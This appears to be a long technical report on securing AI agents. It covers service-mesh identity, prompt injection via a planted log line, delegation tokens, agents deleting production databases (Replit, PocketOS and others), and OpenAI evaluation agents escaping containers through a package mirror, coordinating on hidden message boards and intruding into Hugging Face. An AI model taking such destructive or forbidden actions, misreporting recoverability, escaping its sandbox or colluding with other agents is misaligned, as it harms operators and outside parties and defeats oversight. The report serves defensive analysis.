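Bypass tests are probably the best place to start. They need no language model, because the tester can send the forbidden request directly. A small team could run one in an afternoon. For checkout, a tester would make the gateway permissive and send the tool server a request to scale a disposable service to zero. If the API server allowed it, the team would know that its second line of defence didn't work. The benchmark would take far more work, but it is the only one of the four that could show whether the agent is still useful enough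 to be worth running under the full design.

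## Agents behind a service mesh: what a verified identity proves

The gateway in Podala Narasimha's design recognises each agent by its workload identity, a credential that proves which program is making a request. The certificates that a service mesh checks are one form of workload identity. Zero-trust networking, which requires programs to prove their identity even to other programs in the same cluster, is usually based on these certificates. Red Hat's *Zero trust AI agents on Kubernetes* (2026) describes an attempt to run a group of agents this way.

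### The Kagenti trial

In January 2026 Roy Belio, an engineer at Red Hat, spent two weeks deploying agents on an early version of Kagenti, Red Hat's software for managing agents on Kubernetes. Belio set up coordinator, worker and critic roles and tried two frameworks for building the agents, Goose from the payments company Block and BeeAI from IBM.

Kagenti gave every agent an identity under SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying workloads. The coordinator's identity was `spiffe://localtest.me/ns/beeai-team/sa/beeai-coordinator`, which combines its namespace with the Kubernetes account it runs under. An agent proves its identity with a short-lived certificate that the platform renews automatically. Kagenti also registered each agent with Keycloak, an identity provider that issues temporary access tokens, so Belio didn't have to put long-lived API keys in the agents' configuration.

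The mesh was Istio, in a mode where all the programs on a machine share one proxy. The proxies used mutual TLS, in which each side checks the other's certificate. Belio's rules let agents in the beeai-team namespace call one another and let Kagenti's own components call them. When Belio tested the rules with a request from an unauthorised namespace, the proxy reset the connection before the request reached the agent.

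Each agent had its own identity, but these rules referred only to namespaces, so a hijacked critic could still have sent any task to the worker. The rules also covered only incoming connections and would not have stopped an agent from sending data to an outside server. Belio tried to restrict callers to certain types of HTTP request, but the shared proxy works at the level of connections and ignored the restriction. A second kind of proxy can enforce it, but that would help little here. The agents exchange tasks as structured messages, normally in POST requests, so a rule about request types cannot separate harmful tasks from harmless ones.

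Goose is a command-line tool and could not receive requests from other agents, so Belio wrote a 325-line wrapper for it. BeeAI has a built-in server, and the whole agent took 40 lines. Belio points to three risks in the wrapper: it starts a new process for every request, stores sessions in files named after a session ID, and builds protocol messages by hand. The file storage looks like a real weakness because a carefully chosen ID might lead outside the intended folder. Starting a new process is less worrying than Belio suggests, because the printed code passes the prompt as a single argument without using a shell. For the BeeAI agent, IBM's framework does what the wrapper does for Goose, so an operator has to trust that framework instead.

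The audit trail needed repairs too. The agents were sending their traces to the wrong port, and a filter discarded traces that lacked the expected labels. Neither fault produced an error message, so an operator could have believed the system was recording the agents' actions when it was recording none of them.

The version of Kagenti that Belio used had no way for agents to find one another, so Belio entered their addresses by hand. Changing an agent's software version in Kagenti's configuration did not change the running agent, so an operator could rely on a security fix that had never taken effect. A newer version had added agent discovery and signed agent descriptions by the time Belio's article appeared in March.

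The BeeAI agent printed in the article has an empty list of tools, and none of the requests shown carries a user's identity. The trial therefore tested connections between agents, but not an agent using a tool on behalf of a particular person, which is where identity becomes difficult.

### One request, hop by hop

Suppose an engineer asks the coordinator why checkout is slow. The coordinator asks the worker to look at the logs, and the worker calls a tool server to fetch them. An attacker has planted an instruction in one log line.

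| Hop | What mutual TLS and workload identity establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Browser to coordinator | The browser has reached the real coordinator. The engineer has no workload certificate and logs in separately. | Whether the coordinator will interpret the request as the engineer meant it |
| Coordinator to worker | The caller runs under the coordinator's account, and nobody altered the message on the way. | Which user asked, and whether the message reflects that request or something else the coordinator read |
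| Worker to tool server | The caller runs under the worker's account. | Whose permissions should apply, and which text led to the call |
| Tool server back to worker | The logs come from the real tool server, unaltered. | Who wrote each line, and whether it is true |

The planted line arrives over an encrypted connection from a verified sender. If the worker follows it and makes another call, the tool server receives the same valid certificate as before. The call passes the mesh's identity check because the attacker hasn't impersonated any program.

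*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) argues that a workload's identity confirms what it is, but that an agent's behaviour matters too. The coordinator's certificate would stay the same if someone rewrote its instructions or replaced its model. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) proposes building on SPIFFE with agent-specific attributes and a signed card that declares the actions the agent intends to take. A tool server could then refuse calls outside the declared range, but a hijacked agent would still have its card and could make calls within that range.

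Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, separate the two missing pieces of information into a delegation graph, which records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and a provenance graph, which records where content came from and where it can go. They argue that a decision about a tool call needs both, because the tool server has to establish what authority is available and whether the text behind the call should be allowed to trigger its use. In the checkout example, workload identity places the coordinator and the worker in the delegation graph, but the engineer is missing from it and there is no provenance graph.

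### Adding the user's authority

The easiest way to add the engineer's identity is to give the agent the engineer's own access token, which is called impersonation. Every service then treats the agent as the engineer, with all the rights attached to the token, and the logs don't show whether the agent or the engineer acted.

Delegation keeps the two identities apart, usually through a standard called OAuth token exchange. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes the steps:

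1. The engineer logs in, and the identity provider issues a token.
2. When the agent needs a tool, the agent platform sends this token back to the identity provider and asks for a new one that works only with that tool, has a narrower scope and expires sooner.
3. The identity provider checks the original and issues a token that names the engineer as the subject and the agent as the actor.
4. The tool server verifies the new token and decides whether to allow the call.

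In Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026), a proxy in front of the agent performs the exchange, so the agent's code never handles it. The tool server can then use the certificate to check which program is calling and the token to check whom that program is acting for.

The system still has to decide what the engineer and the agent may do together. Suppose the engineer may read and write to the checkout service, while the agent may read and restart the checkout service and read the payments service.

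| Action | Engineer | Agent | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read A | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Write A | Yes | No | No |
| Read B | No | Yes | No |
| Restart A | No | Yes | No |

A request under both authorities may only read A, because {read A, write A} ∩ {read A, read B, restart A} = {read A}.

Without this rule, the engineer could ask the agent for the payment logs and receive them through the agent's permission to read B. That would make the agent a confused deputy, which *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines as an agent that uses a permission its user lacks. The paper's example is an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The intersection prevents every case that fits this definition, but it also makes the agent less useful. If checkout needs a restart, this engineer cannot restart it through the agent and has to find a colleague with the right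 permission.

Token exchange doesn't calculate the intersection. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin et al.), which defines the standard, leaves the new token's scope to the identity provider's policy. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) adds a policy engine to calculate the intersection, but its tokens depart from the standard in a way that could matter.

The standard puts the user in the subject field and the current agent in an actor field. Earlier agents in the chain go into nested actor fields, which services must ignore when making access decisions. Red Hat's demonstration puts the latest agent in the subject field and the user in the most deeply nested field, and its policy engine checks the user and every agent in the chain.

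This works as long as every service follows Red Hat's convention. One user in the demonstration, Bob, has access to finance and admin documents. Suppose Bob delegates to an agent limited to finance and engineering, and that agent passes the task to another limited to engineering and admin. The three have no department in common, so Red Hat's policy engine would deny access. A service that calculated intersections but followed the standard's rule on nested fields would leave Bob's permissions out of the calculation. Both agents have access to engineering, so Bob would receive engineering documents that he may not open himself.

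Services outside the company are harder to include because they don't accept these tokens. Red Hat's *The last mile* (2026) describes a gateway that works out the intersection and obtains temporary credentials limited to it. For Amazon's S3 storage, the gateway attaches a session policy to an existing role, and Amazon allows only what both permit. Amazon is only partly the backstop against gateway bugs that Red Hat describes, because the gateway writes the session policy, and a bug there could widen access to everything the role allows. The gateway also holds the master credentials for every connected service, so it belongs in the trusted base.

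Red Hat's policy engine denies any request without a user behind it. This is a problem for an agent that responds to alerts, because a monitoring system may start an investigation with no user involved. An operator could create an account for these incidents, but the intersection would then be only as narrow as that account's permissions.

### An injected request inside the intersection

The planted log line might contain an instruction for the worker to fetch last month's checkout logs, which contain customers' addresses, and include them in its answer. Fetching these logs counts as reading A, which the engineer and the agent are both allowed to do. The certificates are valid and the token correctly names both of them, so the tool server returns the logs. If the answer goes to a busy incident channel, people with no right to the addresses will see them.

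A permission to read only the last hour of logs would have stopped this, but someone would have had to derive that limit from a request to find out why checkout was slow. Surapani and colleagues use "authorization envelope" for a structured statement of which operations, objects, recipients and times a task allows. Requests in ordinary language don't include one. The intersection also restricts an agent least when the user is an administrator, and cluster agents are often used by administrators.

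*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) tests how much narrow delegation can limit a hijacked sub-agent. Both authors work for a company that sells a product of this kind. Like Podala Narasimha, they assume that the model is compromised, and they use a small broker outside the model to check each tool call. In 2,000 randomised simulations, a hijacked sub-agent with an ordinary shared token could perform all 8,100 actions in the environment. With the broker, it could perform only the actions its subtask allowed, an average of 1.5.

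The average depends on how small the simulated subtasks were, and a worker diagnosing a real outage would need many more actions. But the comparison shows that a narrow grant stays narrow when the environment grows. Enforcing it takes only about 2.6 microseconds per decision. The attacker can still use whatever the subtask allows, so the claim that the broker blocks confused-deputy attacks applies only to attacks that need more than that.

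The broker also binds each token to one workload, so a stolen copy won't work elsewhere. When Dantuluri and Sundi let the attacker present the victim's workload identity as well, the stolen token worked. They expected this because the design assumes that workload identities are sound. An injected instruction gives an attacker the same access without theft, because the agent itself sends the request with its own certificate and token.

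### Agyn's narrower identities

Benkovich and Valkov (2026) describe Agyn, an open-source platform that doesn't rely on the cluster's service mesh, which they call "too coarse". When a user starts a conversation with an agent, Agyn creates a new instance for that user and task. The instance receives its own certificate through OpenZiti, a separate zero-trust network, and rules list the services it may reach. By default, Agyn stops the instance after five idle minutes and deletes its network identity.

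Agyn runs tools in separate containers beside the agent and gives each secret only to the container that needs it, so the model cannot reveal a password it has never received.

"Too coarse" fairly describes Belio's namespace rules. It is less fair to service meshes in general, because Istio's rules can also name individual identities, which Kagenti had already supplied. Agyn's clearer advantage is that it creates an identity for each instance, whereas a Kagenti coordinator that serves twenty users has the same identity for all of them. An investigator could therefore trace an Agyn certificate to one user's conversation, which would make it easier to find out who had asked for an action.

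Agyn controls who may talk to an agent, but the paper does not describe limiting the agent to permissions that person also has. The agent's files also survive when its identity is deleted, so text planted in them could influence the next instance. Benkovich and Valkov conclude that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials or reach unauthorised services. It could still misuse authorised services through tools that hold their credentials.

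They support the design by comparing features across five platforms, including their own, and report no attack tests. They list finer network rules, firm spending limits and wider permission checks as unfinished work.

### Ordinary service or distinct threat model?

Belio advises operators to treat agents as network services. An agent in Kubernetes receives requests, calls other services and returns responses. It therefore needs identity, authorisation, encryption and an audit trail, just as a microservice does (a small, separately deployed program that these clusters usually run). *AI Identity* (2026) reports that Block already runs SPIFFE identities together with OAuth in production, which suggests that the approach is practical.

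*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys hardware that protects programs from the cloud operator. It accepts that agents share most of their infrastructure with microservices, but argues that four properties of agents call for a distinct threat model. Comparing agents with an ordinary microservice makes each property easier to judge.

**Data can redirect the agent.** Prompt injection can change what an agent does without defeating any authentication. Forough and colleagues see no meaningful equivalent in traditional microservices. SQL injection seems similar, because text that someone types into a web form becomes part of a database command, but prepared statements reliably prevent it. Nobody has found an equally reliable defence for language models. The property therefore still distinguishes agents from microservices, though more because agents lack such a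 defence than because the attack is new.

**Authorisation is implicit.** Microservices check permissions at typed interfaces, while an agent's effective permissions, according to the survey, are embedded in its instructions and conversation. This is true of many deployments, but a tool server can check an agent's token and arguments as it would check another program's. Dantuluri and Sundi found that three widely used frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, include no such check by default, so developers have to add it. Even with that check, the task itself is still described in ordinary language, and so is the information needed to make a permission narrow enough.

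**State accumulates without clear limits.** This is the weakest of the four properties. Microservices may keep little data themselves, but the databases and caches behind them hold it for years. The survey's example is LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability that let one customer reconstruct another's conversation from data left in shared GPU memory. An ordinary program that kept sensitive data in that memory would have been exposed too. An agent's stored text carries an unusual risk because the model may later follow it as an instruction, but this is a delayed form of the first property.

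**Delegation does not preserve intent.** According to the survey, one microservice calls another with a token that carries exactly the permissions it was granted, while agents pass on the user's purpose in language that any of them can change. This contrast holds for intent but not for authority. Real microservices often share broad credentials, and token exchange can narrow agents' authority at each hop too. Neither kind of system can prove that the final action matches what the user wanted, but a reviewer can at least check a microservice's calls before it is deployed.

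Belio and the survey disagree less than they seem to. Belio lists what agents need from a network but doesn't claim that those things are enough, and the survey doesn't suggest doing without them. Standards bodies had not settled the matter either. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues used a draft from the US standards agency NIST, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, to ask the public how agentic architectures differ from microservices and how an agent might convey the intent of its actions.

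A threat model for microservices usually includes a compromised service, as Cilium's does, so much of it also applies to a hijacked agent. The difference is in how often the compromise happens and how much effort it takes. To take over a microservice, an attacker normally needs a flaw that its developers can later fix. An agent may be hijacked just by reading a log line that contains an attacker's instructions, and no software update reliably prevents that. Operators can keep the adversaries they already model but should add Podala Narasimha's fully compromised agent, which would still hold a valid certificate and token.

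## Agents that damage production with valid permissions

An agent can also do serious damage when nobody has attacked it and every access control works as configured. Podala Narasimha calls this "benign failure" in a threat model. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, a company that sells security tools for AI agents, counts 188 examples. The count leaves out agents that ran without trouble, so it isn't a failure rate.

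It helps to distinguish instructions, permissions and reversibility in each incident. An instruction is a written request that the agent not do something, which the agent may fail to follow. A permission is enforced by a system outside the agent, such as a database that rejects deletions from the agent's account. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the result.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language descriptions. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. According to SaaStr's account, he warned the agent about the freeze eleven times in capital letters. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) seems to connect those warnings to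 a different problem, a database that the agent had filled with 4,000 fictional people. In both accounts, Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes.

The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. At the time, Replit apps used a single database for both development and live customer data. The agent needed to write to that database to build the app, so it could also change the live records. Lemkin had assumed that the development and live databases were separate.

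According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands after some database queries returned nothing. The commands deleted records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked (Fortune, 2025). This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour without access to what caused it.

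The agent admitted the deletion but said a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described rollback as covering database changes. The agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it may have guessed. If Lemkin had believed it, he would have permanently lost data that could have been recovered.

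Most of the public evidence consists of Lemkin's posts and screenshots. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on 20 July, writing that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database".

Replit responded by enforcing the instruction with permissions. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. The agent can still change the structure of the development database, and publishing the app applies those changes to production. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. The restriction covers only the production database that Replit manages, so a user who connects an outside database has to limit the credentials for it separately.

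Code freezes were harder to fix. On 20 July Lemkin tried another one, and the agent broke it within seconds. Replit promised a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without risking changes, but SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze. A freeze that did not depend on the agent's compliance would have to revoke the agent's write access until someone lifted the freeze.

### Three later incidents

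In December 2025 an AWS service went down after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. They said the interruption lasted 13 hours and began when Kiro chose to delete and rebuild an environment. The tool had the same permissions as its operator, and the engineers did not need a second person's approval.

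Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved but calls this a coincidence and attributes the incident to "misconfigured access controls". It says the interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one region, and that no customers contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". In both accounts, the permissions were too broad. The accounts differ on whether the agent's choice matters, and on a second outage that the Financial Times reported and Amazon denies.

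In February 2026, Claude Code deleted a course platform with two and a half years of student work. The person responsible, alexeyondata, describes the incident in detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. The developer was using Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a state file listing the ones it manages. The state file was on an old computer, so Terraform behaved as if nothing existed and started creating duplicates.

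The agent advised keeping the two projects separate, but the developer combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The developer later told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and then gave it an archive containing the old state file. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. It then proposed using Terraform to destroy everything in the file, since Terraform had created those resources. The developer found this logical and let it continue.

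In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy used for tests, when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that it wrongly treated as part of staging only. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the deletion request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings.

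PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. Crane writes that Railway offered no narrower tokens. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens were available but concedes that the setup process made the broadest kind the easiest to choose.

| Incident | Instruction | Permission | Reversibility |
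|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Change nothing without permission | Write access to a database shared by development and production | Rollback worked, although the agent reported that it could not |
| AWS, December 2025 | Not public | An engineer's role, broader than expected, with no second approval | Service returned after 13 hours, according to the Financial Times; no reported data loss |
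| Course platform, February 2026 | Delete only the duplicates | Full control of production through Terraform | AWS restored a snapshot that the customer could not see, after 24 hours |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Run no destructive commands unless asked | A token for the entire Railway account | Railway recovered the data after PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup |

The PocketOS rule that the agent quoted afterwards prohibited destructive "git commands", which change a project's code history, so its wording did not cover deleting a storage volume. A careful person would have understood that the rule's purpose also covered the deletion. Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

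None of these customers could count on getting the data back. Lemkin had to disregard what the agent reported, and the other two customers who lost data depended on their providers' copies. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a worse outcome, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and backups saved only part of the data.

### Why the infrastructure reports normal operation

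Railway's API accepted the PocketOS deletion because the token was valid. Abdelwahab notes that the API would have treated a request from an automated deployment script the same way.

If an agent has permission to scale a Kubernetes service and sets it to zero copies, the orchestrator would stop every copy and report success, because the cluster would then match its recorded configuration. A service mesh checks the agent's certificate and its connection to a database, but not the commands sent over that connection.

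Monitoring records the damaging call as a successful request from a known account. Podala Narasimha recommends watching for bursts of denied calls, which can reveal a prompt injection, but an agent with enough permission produces no denials. Monitoring may well detect the resulting outage, but it might not if the agent has deleted rows and left the tables in place. The app can then report quickly and without errors that it has no bookings, and a health check that tests only whether the app responds will pass.

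An operator could set an alert for any deletion of a production database, whoever requests it. The alert would shorten the investigation, but in the PocketOS case it would have arrived after the data was gone.

### Credentials and proposals

The most direct control is to keep production credentials away from agents that don't need them. Giving an agent a staging account is not enough if it can read a file containing a production token, as PocketOS found. Railway now offers agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens, limits access to chosen projects and leaves no token on disk. The connection also restricts agents to predefined tools. An agent can still use one of those tools on the wrong object, so Abdelwahab's claim that this restriction makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

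An operations agent usually needs some access to production. Podala Narasimha suggests pairing every tool that changes something with one that only proposes the change. The agent can then open a pull request or produce a preview, and a person decides whether to apply the change. Under this scheme, deletion requires approval even in development, and the API server refuses it in production.

Requiring a person to approve an agent's proposed changes protects production only if the reviewer catches the harmful ones. Suppose an agent makes 40 requests a day and one request a month would cause an outage. Over 20 working days the reviewer sees 800 requests, 799 of them harmless. At two minutes each, a proper review takes 80 minutes a day. Most people would start skimming long before the harmful request arrived, a problem known as approval fatigue. Automatically allowing reads and blocking deletions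 would leave the reviewer fewer requests to judge.

In the Terraform case, one attentive person considered one proposal and found the reasoning convincing, so fatigue does not explain what happened. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario), a list of risks from a nonprofit security organisation, includes confident explanations that lead people to approve harmful actions. The developer needed a list of what Terraform was about to destroy. Terraform normally displays one and asks for confirmation, but the developer's timeline describes the command as auto-approved, which skips that step.

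### Restarting a service when the database is at fault

In one walkthrough, Podala Narasimha describes an agent that keeps restarting a service whose real problem is in a database. The paper gives no numbers, so the ones below are invented.

A shop's checkout service receives 100 orders a minute, and a slow database query makes 30 of them fail. The agent restarts checkout. The new copies all load product data from the already slow database, so failures rise to 60 a minute for two minutes and then return to 30. After five minutes the agent detects that the error rate is still high and restarts checkout again. An engineer would need 20 minutes to find and fix the query, but the alert went to the agent, and without a limit on restarts, no engineer looks at the problem for an hour.

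| Rule | Restarts | Engineer called | Fault fixed | Failed orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 12 | Minute 60 | Minute 80 | 3,120 |
| Three attempts | 3 | Minute 15 | Minute 35 | 1,230 |
| Stop if a restart doesn't help | 1 | Minute 5 | Minute 25 | 810 |

Each total is 30 failed orders per minute until the fix, plus 60 per restart. The limit of three prevents 1,890 failed orders, 540 by avoiding nine restarts and 1,350 by calling the engineer 45 minutes sooner. A limit that stopped the agent without alerting anyone would therefore lose most of the benefit.

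Podala Narasimha's design combines two controls of this kind. An action budget caps an agent's tool calls or changes in a given period, or its spending. A circuit breaker suspends the agent and hands the incident to a person when the agent's approach appears to be failing. The paper suggests three triggers: repeated failed repairs of the same object, repeated policy denials, and a change that does not improve the signal that started the incident. The last trigger, which corresponds to the bottom row of the table, performs best here, but it would also stop an agent whose second restart would have worked.

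The gateway, or another component outside the agent, has to keep the count. If the count is only in the agent's context, it resets to zero whenever an alert starts a new investigation. The count should also include every change to checkout, or the agent could use up its restarts and begin changing the number of copies. An ordinary rate limit is a poor substitute because twelve restarts in an hour is not an unusual rate of requests.

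The paper's gateway policy requires an engineer to approve every production restart, so this loop could occur only if someone kept approving it. A tired engineer could plausibly do so at three in the morning, when each request looks reasonable in isolation. The breaker would then protect checkout from the engineer's mistakes as well as the agent's. But the paper includes no configuration for budgets or breakers, so an operator would have to build them from the description.

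Neither control helps much against a single destructive call. A limit of three deletions, for example, would not have prevented the damage at PocketOS. The limit should be zero for actions that nobody can undo.

### Backups the agent cannot reach

PocketOS had backups, but Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so the request that deleted the volume deleted them too. Deleting the course platform's database also deleted its automatic snapshots. Both sets of backups protected against some faults, but not against someone with permission to delete the original.

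Keeping a backup out of an agent's reach requires separate credentials, and preferably a separate account. While waiting for AWS to restore the course platform's database, the platform's developer created backup copies outside Terraform's control and turned on deletion protection. The developer acknowledges that anyone with sufficient access can turn that protection off with a command. It would stop an accidental deletion, but an agent trying to get past an error might disable it.

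The developer also tests the backups. Every night an automated job restores the latest one to a new database, runs a simple query and keeps the copy ready for use. This would reveal a broken backup before anyone needed it. Restoring a backup still loses any work done since it was made, which is 21 hours of work if the backup was made at 2 a.m. and the deletion happened at 11 p.m.

Delayed deletion can close that gap. Railway's dashboard already waited 48 hours before deleting a volume, but its API deleted immediately, and the agent used the API. Railway has since added the same delay to API deletions and backup deletions. The delay protects data even if the agent is wrong about what it is deleting, provided the agent cannot skip the delay and someone notices in time.

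### Are these ordinary access-control mistakes?

Amazon argues that the December incident could have happened with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". Much evidence supports this view. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes how Google's own cloud service deleted the infrastructure of a fund with $124 billion. The fund survived because it kept a backup with another company. Prisma, which makes database tools, says that older versions suggested a full reset when a database got into a state they could not handle. People followed the suggestion and lost their data, and later their agents did the same. The developer of the course platform accepts the blame rather than putting it on the agent.

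The remedies also existed long before language models. Engineers already separated production from development, limited what each credential could do and stored backups elsewhere. A company that had done all three would have avoided most of the damage in these cases.

Companies often leave permissions broad because they trust employees not to use all of them. An engineer fixing a login problem in staging is unlikely to delete a volume, even if their token for managing domains allows it. An engineer who has heard about a freeze will usually respect it. This judgement acts as an informal safeguard, and the agents at Replit and PocketOS did not exercise it. The same permission can therefore carry more risk when an agent holds it.

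Sotiropoulos and colleagues classify the Replit case under "rogue agents", a category that covers misalignment and concealment. The public evidence doesn't establish either. The agent's false statement about rollback may have been concealment, or the agent may have lacked the documentation and guessed.

Nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether agents cause these incidents more often than people do. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal Amazon document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon says only one of those incidents involved AI. To find out, a company would have to compare how often similar changes by engineers and by agents with the same permissions needed repair.

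Before giving an agent an engineer's role, an operator can list every action the role permits and identify the ones the company could not undo. The permissions for those actions are the first to remove, even if no engineer has ever misused them.

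## OpenAI's research cluster and the Hugging Face intrusion, May to July 2026

OpenAI's agents started with much less access than the agents at Replit and PocketOS, which already had what they needed to delete data. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were working in containers with no direct internet connection. Within a week, some of them had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. They were looking for a way to pass ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software.

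Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it or OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* followed on 26 August, after outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, had helped check the main findings.

### A container, a network boundary and a package mirror

OpenAI ran its training and testing workloads in containers, one for each run. Each container gave the agent a computer with tools such as a shell and Python, and separate controls limited what the agent could reach over the network. Some workloads had no internet access, and others could load web pages through a central cache.

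Agents often need to install software packages. OpenAI did not want containers to contact public package sites directly, so it ran an internal package mirror, a server that downloads packages from those sites and provides copies. The mirror was JFrog's Artifactory, and many workloads logged in to it with the same credential. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the mirror had its own internet access so it could fetch packages.

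OpenAI says these controls addressed three risks: uncontrolled outbound traffic, forbidden destinations and too little visibility of a model's network activity. The designers therefore expected that an agent might contact the wrong address. The list doesn't cover agents that take over the mirror or cooperate with agents in other runs, but OpenAI hasn't published a full threat model for the environment.

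To measure the models' full ability on ExploitGym, OpenAI also turned off the classifiers that stop its products from doing dangerous cyber work. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never planned to release. Some also came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, running with reduced safeguards.

### From a note in May to the link on 20 July

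| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note in the mirror, asking other agents for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the mirror | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Gained administrator control of the mirror | |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
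| 4–6 July | Overloaded the mirror until it became unavailable | Responders found the compromise, took the mirror offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | |
| 17 July | | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
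| 19 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI Kubernetes cluster | Responders investigated an alert and began stopping the runs |
| 20 July | | Connected its own agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |

The trouble began with tasks that agents could not finish. On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to fill in a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't open. The agent tried to get out through the mirror and failed, but it left a file there. Four days later an agent in another run needed a protein database that was missing. It reasoned that another agent might have a copy and left a note in the mirror asking for one. Other agents found such notes and added their own. The shared credential already let them write to the mirror, so they didn't need to exploit a software flaw.

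The repair in early July removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights. It also incidentally erased the message board. The rebuilt mirror came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and agents reached an outside website at 00:06 on 8 July. That afternoon an agent started a new board using a feature of the mirror that required no login. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents on the main board and about 700 in the attack on Hugging Face, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched.

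The research model's training may explain why a new board appeared so quickly. The model was in training while agents still had the first board and its route to the internet. OpenAI's later review found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs that produced the model. Rebuilding a server, which removes what an intruder left there, would not undo anything the model had learned in training.

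On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Over the next three days, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single container to high-level access on several clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

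OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the intrusion almost by chance, through a routine request to cancel credentials (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). On 20 July, its responders contacted Hugging Face after finding Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation.

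### The assumptions that failed

By late August OpenAI had made some of the changes below and was still building others.

| Assumption | What happened | Control changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A container with no direct internet access cannot reach the internet | Agents went through the mirror, which had access | OpenAI removed the mirror from this environment and added a second, separate layer of network controls |
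| Agents in separate runs cannot affect one another | They exchanged notes, tools and credentials through the mirror | Responders disabled 311 storage areas used as message boards; OpenAI now watches for unauthorised coordination |
| Supporting software will enforce its own permissions | Agents found flaws that JFrog did not know about | OpenAI reported the flaws and began using its own models to look for more |
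| Repairing the known flaw makes it safe to restart | Agents were online again a day after evaluations resumed | OpenAI approves restarts workload by workload |
| Responders can assess each alert separately | Nobody with authority to stop the runs connected the warnings | New escalation rules say who must respond and who can stop a run |
| An isolated test can do without production monitoring | The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations | OpenAI requires them for tool-using training and tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
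| Processing a customer's dataset is safe (Hugging Face) | A malicious dataset ran code on a worker, and the agents moved on from there | Hugging Face closed the routes to code execution and tightened admission controls on its clusters |

### The mirror as a permitted exit

In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described "a highly isolated environment" in which models could use the network only to install packages. This was a fair description of the container. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet directly. The agent then sent its request through the mirror, which the controls allowed it to contact.

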